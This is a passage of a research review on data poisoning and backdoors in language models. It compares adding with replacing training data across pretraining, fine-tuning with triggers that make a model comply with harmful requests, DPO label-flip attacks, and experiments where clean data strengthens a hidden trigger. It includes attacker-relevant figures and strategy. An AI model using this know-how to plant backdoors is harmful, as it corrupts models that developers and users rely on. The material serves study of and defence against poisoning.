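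Their procedure combines adding and replacing. They keep every clean document in the data files, insert the poisoned documents between them, and convert the ratio of poisoned to clean data, ε, into a share of the total, ε/(1 + ε). But the poisoned and clean models train on the same number of tokens. In a run of 8.7 billion tokens, a ratio of 10% would give about 7.9 billion clean tokens and 0.8 billion poisoned ones. The measured damage therefore includes the effect of losing 0.8 billion clean tokens.

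Halder and colleagues find that the damage approximately follows a power law,

relative rise in perplexity ≈ C · λ^a,

where λ is the poison share, and C and the exponent a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. The exponent is generally not a whole number, which simple theory doesn't predict. If the training loss varies smoothly, a little poison moves the parameters by a distance proportional to λ. A model trained on clean data starts at the bottom of a valley in the loss, where a small step raises the loss by roughly the square of its length, so a should be 2.

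To explain the other exponents, the researchers built a regression model that they could solve exactly. Each example carries information about one parameter, and a few examples carry far more than the rest. The chance that an example's strength exceeds t is t^(−q), so a smaller q means more extreme examples. The learner caps the influence of strong examples. A high cap preserves more of the real signal but lets the poison do more harm, and the best cap depends on how much poison there is. With that cap, the extra error follows one of two laws:

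- λ^(q/(q+2)) when the number of parameters grows in proportion to the data. Each parameter then has only a few clean examples behind it, so a single poisoned one can spoil it.
- λ^(2−2/q) when there is ample data for every parameter, because the clean examples dilute the poison everywhere.

If q is 2, the exponents are 0.5 and 1. Reducing the poison share by a factor of 100 then reduces the damage by a factor of 10 or 100, compared with 10,000 in the smooth case. Halder and colleagues confirmed both laws in simulations. Their account of real language models is more tentative because it assumes that limited training time acts like the cap.

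The theory is consistent with a backdoor needing a constant number of poisoned documents, but it doesn't test this, because it concerns perplexity on clean text and not whether the backdoor works. Between Souly and colleagues' smallest and largest standard runs, 250 documents' share of the training data falls by a factor of about 22. A power law in that share suggests that the damage to ordinary text would shrink too, while the backdoor keeps working. An attacker may therefore need only a fixed number of documents to plant a backdoor, but probably needs a percentage of the data to degrade the model.

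For the second attacker, the power law implies that replacing random clean tokens with poisoned ones does (1 + ε)^a times as much damage as adding the same number of poisoned tokens. If a is 1, replacement does 0.1% more damage when ε is 0.1%, and 10% more when ε is 10%.

### Fine-tuning on small datasets

After pretraining, developers fine-tune a model on a much smaller set of examples. A few dozen poisoned examples can then be several per cent of the data, so it ought to matter more whether they replace clean examples or are added to them.

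Souly and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on questions and answers. They poisoned an example by attaching a trigger to the question and swapping the English answer for a German one, so each poisoned example replaced the original. With sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, the attack's success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, which is 5–9% of the smallest set but less than 0.1% of the largest.

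They found the same pattern when they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model, to comply with harmful requests that contain a trigger. They summarised the success rate with the formula

success = 0.86 · N^(−0.86^m),

where N is the size of the whole set and m the number of poisoned examples. By this formula, 80% success takes about 30 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 and 34 in a set of 100,000. Adding 30 examples to 1,000 instead of replacing 30 would raise N to 1,030, which the attacker could offset with 0.03 of an extra example. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit almost as well, but any formula close to their data would make the gap tiny.

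Training choices had far larger effects. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, lowering the learning rate (the size of each training step) to a sixteenth raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90. When all the poison came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, enough clean examples afterwards nearly eliminated the backdoor. An attacker who could delete those later examples might therefore gain a lot, even though the amount of clean data makes little difference when the poison is spread evenly.

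In the Llama experiments, changing the number of poisoned examples also changed the clean data, because each set contained an equal number of refusals of harmful requests without the trigger. In a set of 1,000 with 100 poisoned examples, another 100 were refusals and 800 were harmless instructions. One more poisoned example in a set of that size would require one more refusal, so together they would replace two harmless instructions.

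### Flipping preferences

Developers also train models on human preferences. An annotator marks the better of two answers to the same prompt, and training makes the model more likely to give answers like the one marked. An attacker can add new comparisons or replace existing ones by flipping their labels. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes RankPoison, a replacement attack in which a malicious annotator flips labels to make a model write longer answers.

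Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, analyse label flips in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model directly on preference comparisons. For a simplified model that scores answers by a weighted sum of fixed features, they prove that flipping a given label shifts the gradient by the same amount whatever the model's current parameters.

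This is because comparisons pull on the model as examples do in logistic regression, where the pulls of an example and its contradictory copy always add up to 1. Flipping a comparison removes the original's pull and adds the contradictory copy's.

While the model still agrees with the annotators, most of that total comes from the flipped copy, so adding one works almost as well as flipping the original. But suppose the annotators preferred answer A to answer B, and the attacker wants the model to end up 90% sure of B. When the model reaches that level, removing the original supplies 0.9 of the total and adding a flipped copy supplies only 0.1.

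For example, if 100 identical comparisons all favour A, and we ignore the term in DPO that keeps the model close to its starting point, an attacker can make the model favour B with 90% probability by flipping 90 of them or adding 900 that favour B. Adding takes ten times as many comparisons as flipping, as it does for any attacker who needs a 90% share. The gap arises because every clean comparison here opposes the attacker, unlike the clean text in the backdoor experiments.

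Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, study an attacker who can only add comparisons. They derive upper and lower bounds on how many comparisons the attacker needs to teach a model a chosen behaviour. According to Yang and colleagues' summary, this number grows linearly with the size of the original dataset. The analysis caps a single example's pull at about 0.278, the same cap used in Lu and colleagues' threshold for logistic regression.

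The number of label flips an attacker needs also grows with the amount of clean data. Yang and colleagues prove that this number must be at least proportional to the total pull of the clean data at the attacker's target. Doubling the clean comparisons in the example would double the requirement to 180 flips or 1,800 additions.

An attacker who flips labels is also limited to the comparisons already in the dataset, so some targets may be out of reach however many labels they flip. Nika and colleagues' attacker, who adds comparisons, can write new answers to produce almost any pull. An attacker who could replace whole comparisons would have both advantages, but neither paper studies this case. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026), which proposes defences for DPO, also limits the attacker to a budget of flips.

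### When clean data helps the attacker

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases where poison that does almost nothing on its own creates a backdoor once the trainer adds clean examples. In these cases, having less clean data hurts an attacker who replaces it, although it is supposed to help by leaving less to overcome. Earlier studies had found that clean data either made little difference or weakened an attack. Clarke and colleagues cite one in which a backdoor in preference data failed when less than about 5% of the data was poisoned.

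In the main experiment, researchers told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The resulting 5,000 lists contain no German words. When the researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on these lists alone, it never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users to the training data, the fine-tuned model answered 72% of Michael's questions in German, and none from anyone else.

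The extra training time doesn't explain this. Training on the poisoned lists alone for as many steps produced no German, and using 20 times as many poisoned lists produced at most 4%.

The effect also appeared in three quite different settings:

- Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 600 obsolete bird names in answers to Michael. With 20,000 current bird names added for other users, the share of answers to Michael written as if in the 19th century rose from 8.1% to 71.9%.
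- They trained the model on examples of cheating on tests, under an instruction that asked it to pass at any cost. Under that instruction, 6.7% of its answers to other questions were harmful or otherwise misaligned when all 970 examples were poisoned, and 15.7% when only 20% were.
- They put a white patch on the digits 0 to 4, labelled them "7", and trained a small image classifier on 500 of them along with correctly labelled digits of other kinds. It called 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s a "7". Adding 9,000 normal digits from 0 to 4 raised this to 60.5%.

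Clarke and colleagues suggest that clean examples help the model to identify the trigger. Every poisoned list has two features, the number task and the name Michael, and the model could connect German with either. Without clean lists, the model connects German with the task, which is more prominent, and the connection never shows in ordinary conversation. Clean lists contain the same task without the hidden trait, so the model connects German with the name instead.

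They turn this idea into a simple regression model, in which the fraction of the trait that the model learns is

L = 1 / (1 + c/m + c/(a + q·k)).

Here m is the number of poisoned examples, k is the number of clean ones, and q measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants measure how hard it is for training to change the model's response to the task (a) and to the trigger (c). Adding poisoned examples leaves k unchanged, while replacing clean examples with them reduces k by m. The table applies the formula to 30,000 clean examples of the same task (q = 1), with a = 50 and c = 1,500, the values Clarke and colleagues chose for illustration.

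| Poisoned examples | Trait learned if the attacker adds them | Trait learned if they replace clean ones |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 65% | 64% |
| 15,000 | 87% | 83% |
| 27,000 | 90% | 65% |
| 30,000 | 91% | 3% |

In this model, replacing clean examples with poisoned ones is always worse for the attacker than adding the same number of poisoned examples, and replacing all the clean examples destroys the backdoor. Experiments with training sets of a fixed size also show the backdoor's success rising and then falling as the poisoned share grows. With 30,000 number lists in total, the rate of German answers peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the lists were poisoned and was zero when all were.

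A higher poison share can therefore make an attack less effective. Replacement is still not a weaker ability, because an attacker who can replace data can choose to replace only some of it. When Clarke and colleagues swapped all the clean number lists for general instructions, the German answers disappeared, so an attacker would want to keep the clean examples that most resemble the poison and delete unrelated ones.

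Dilution helps only up to a point. Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned lists even with 100,000 clean ones, and the effect weakened again when the poison was so rare that many training batches contained none. A second model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned the backdoor from about 50,000 poisoned lists without any clean data. The experiments cover only fine-tuning, on two small language models and one image classifier. Souly and colleagues' results may look different partly because their data always contained plenty of text without the trigger, including a matching refusal for every poisoned example in the Llama experiments.

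Lu and colleagues warned that testing an attack without clean data can make it look stronger than it is, and Clarke and colleagues show that this can also make an attack look weaker. A developer who checks a suspicious dataset by training a model on it alone could find nothing wrong, then create the backdoor by mixing the dataset with clean data of the same kind.
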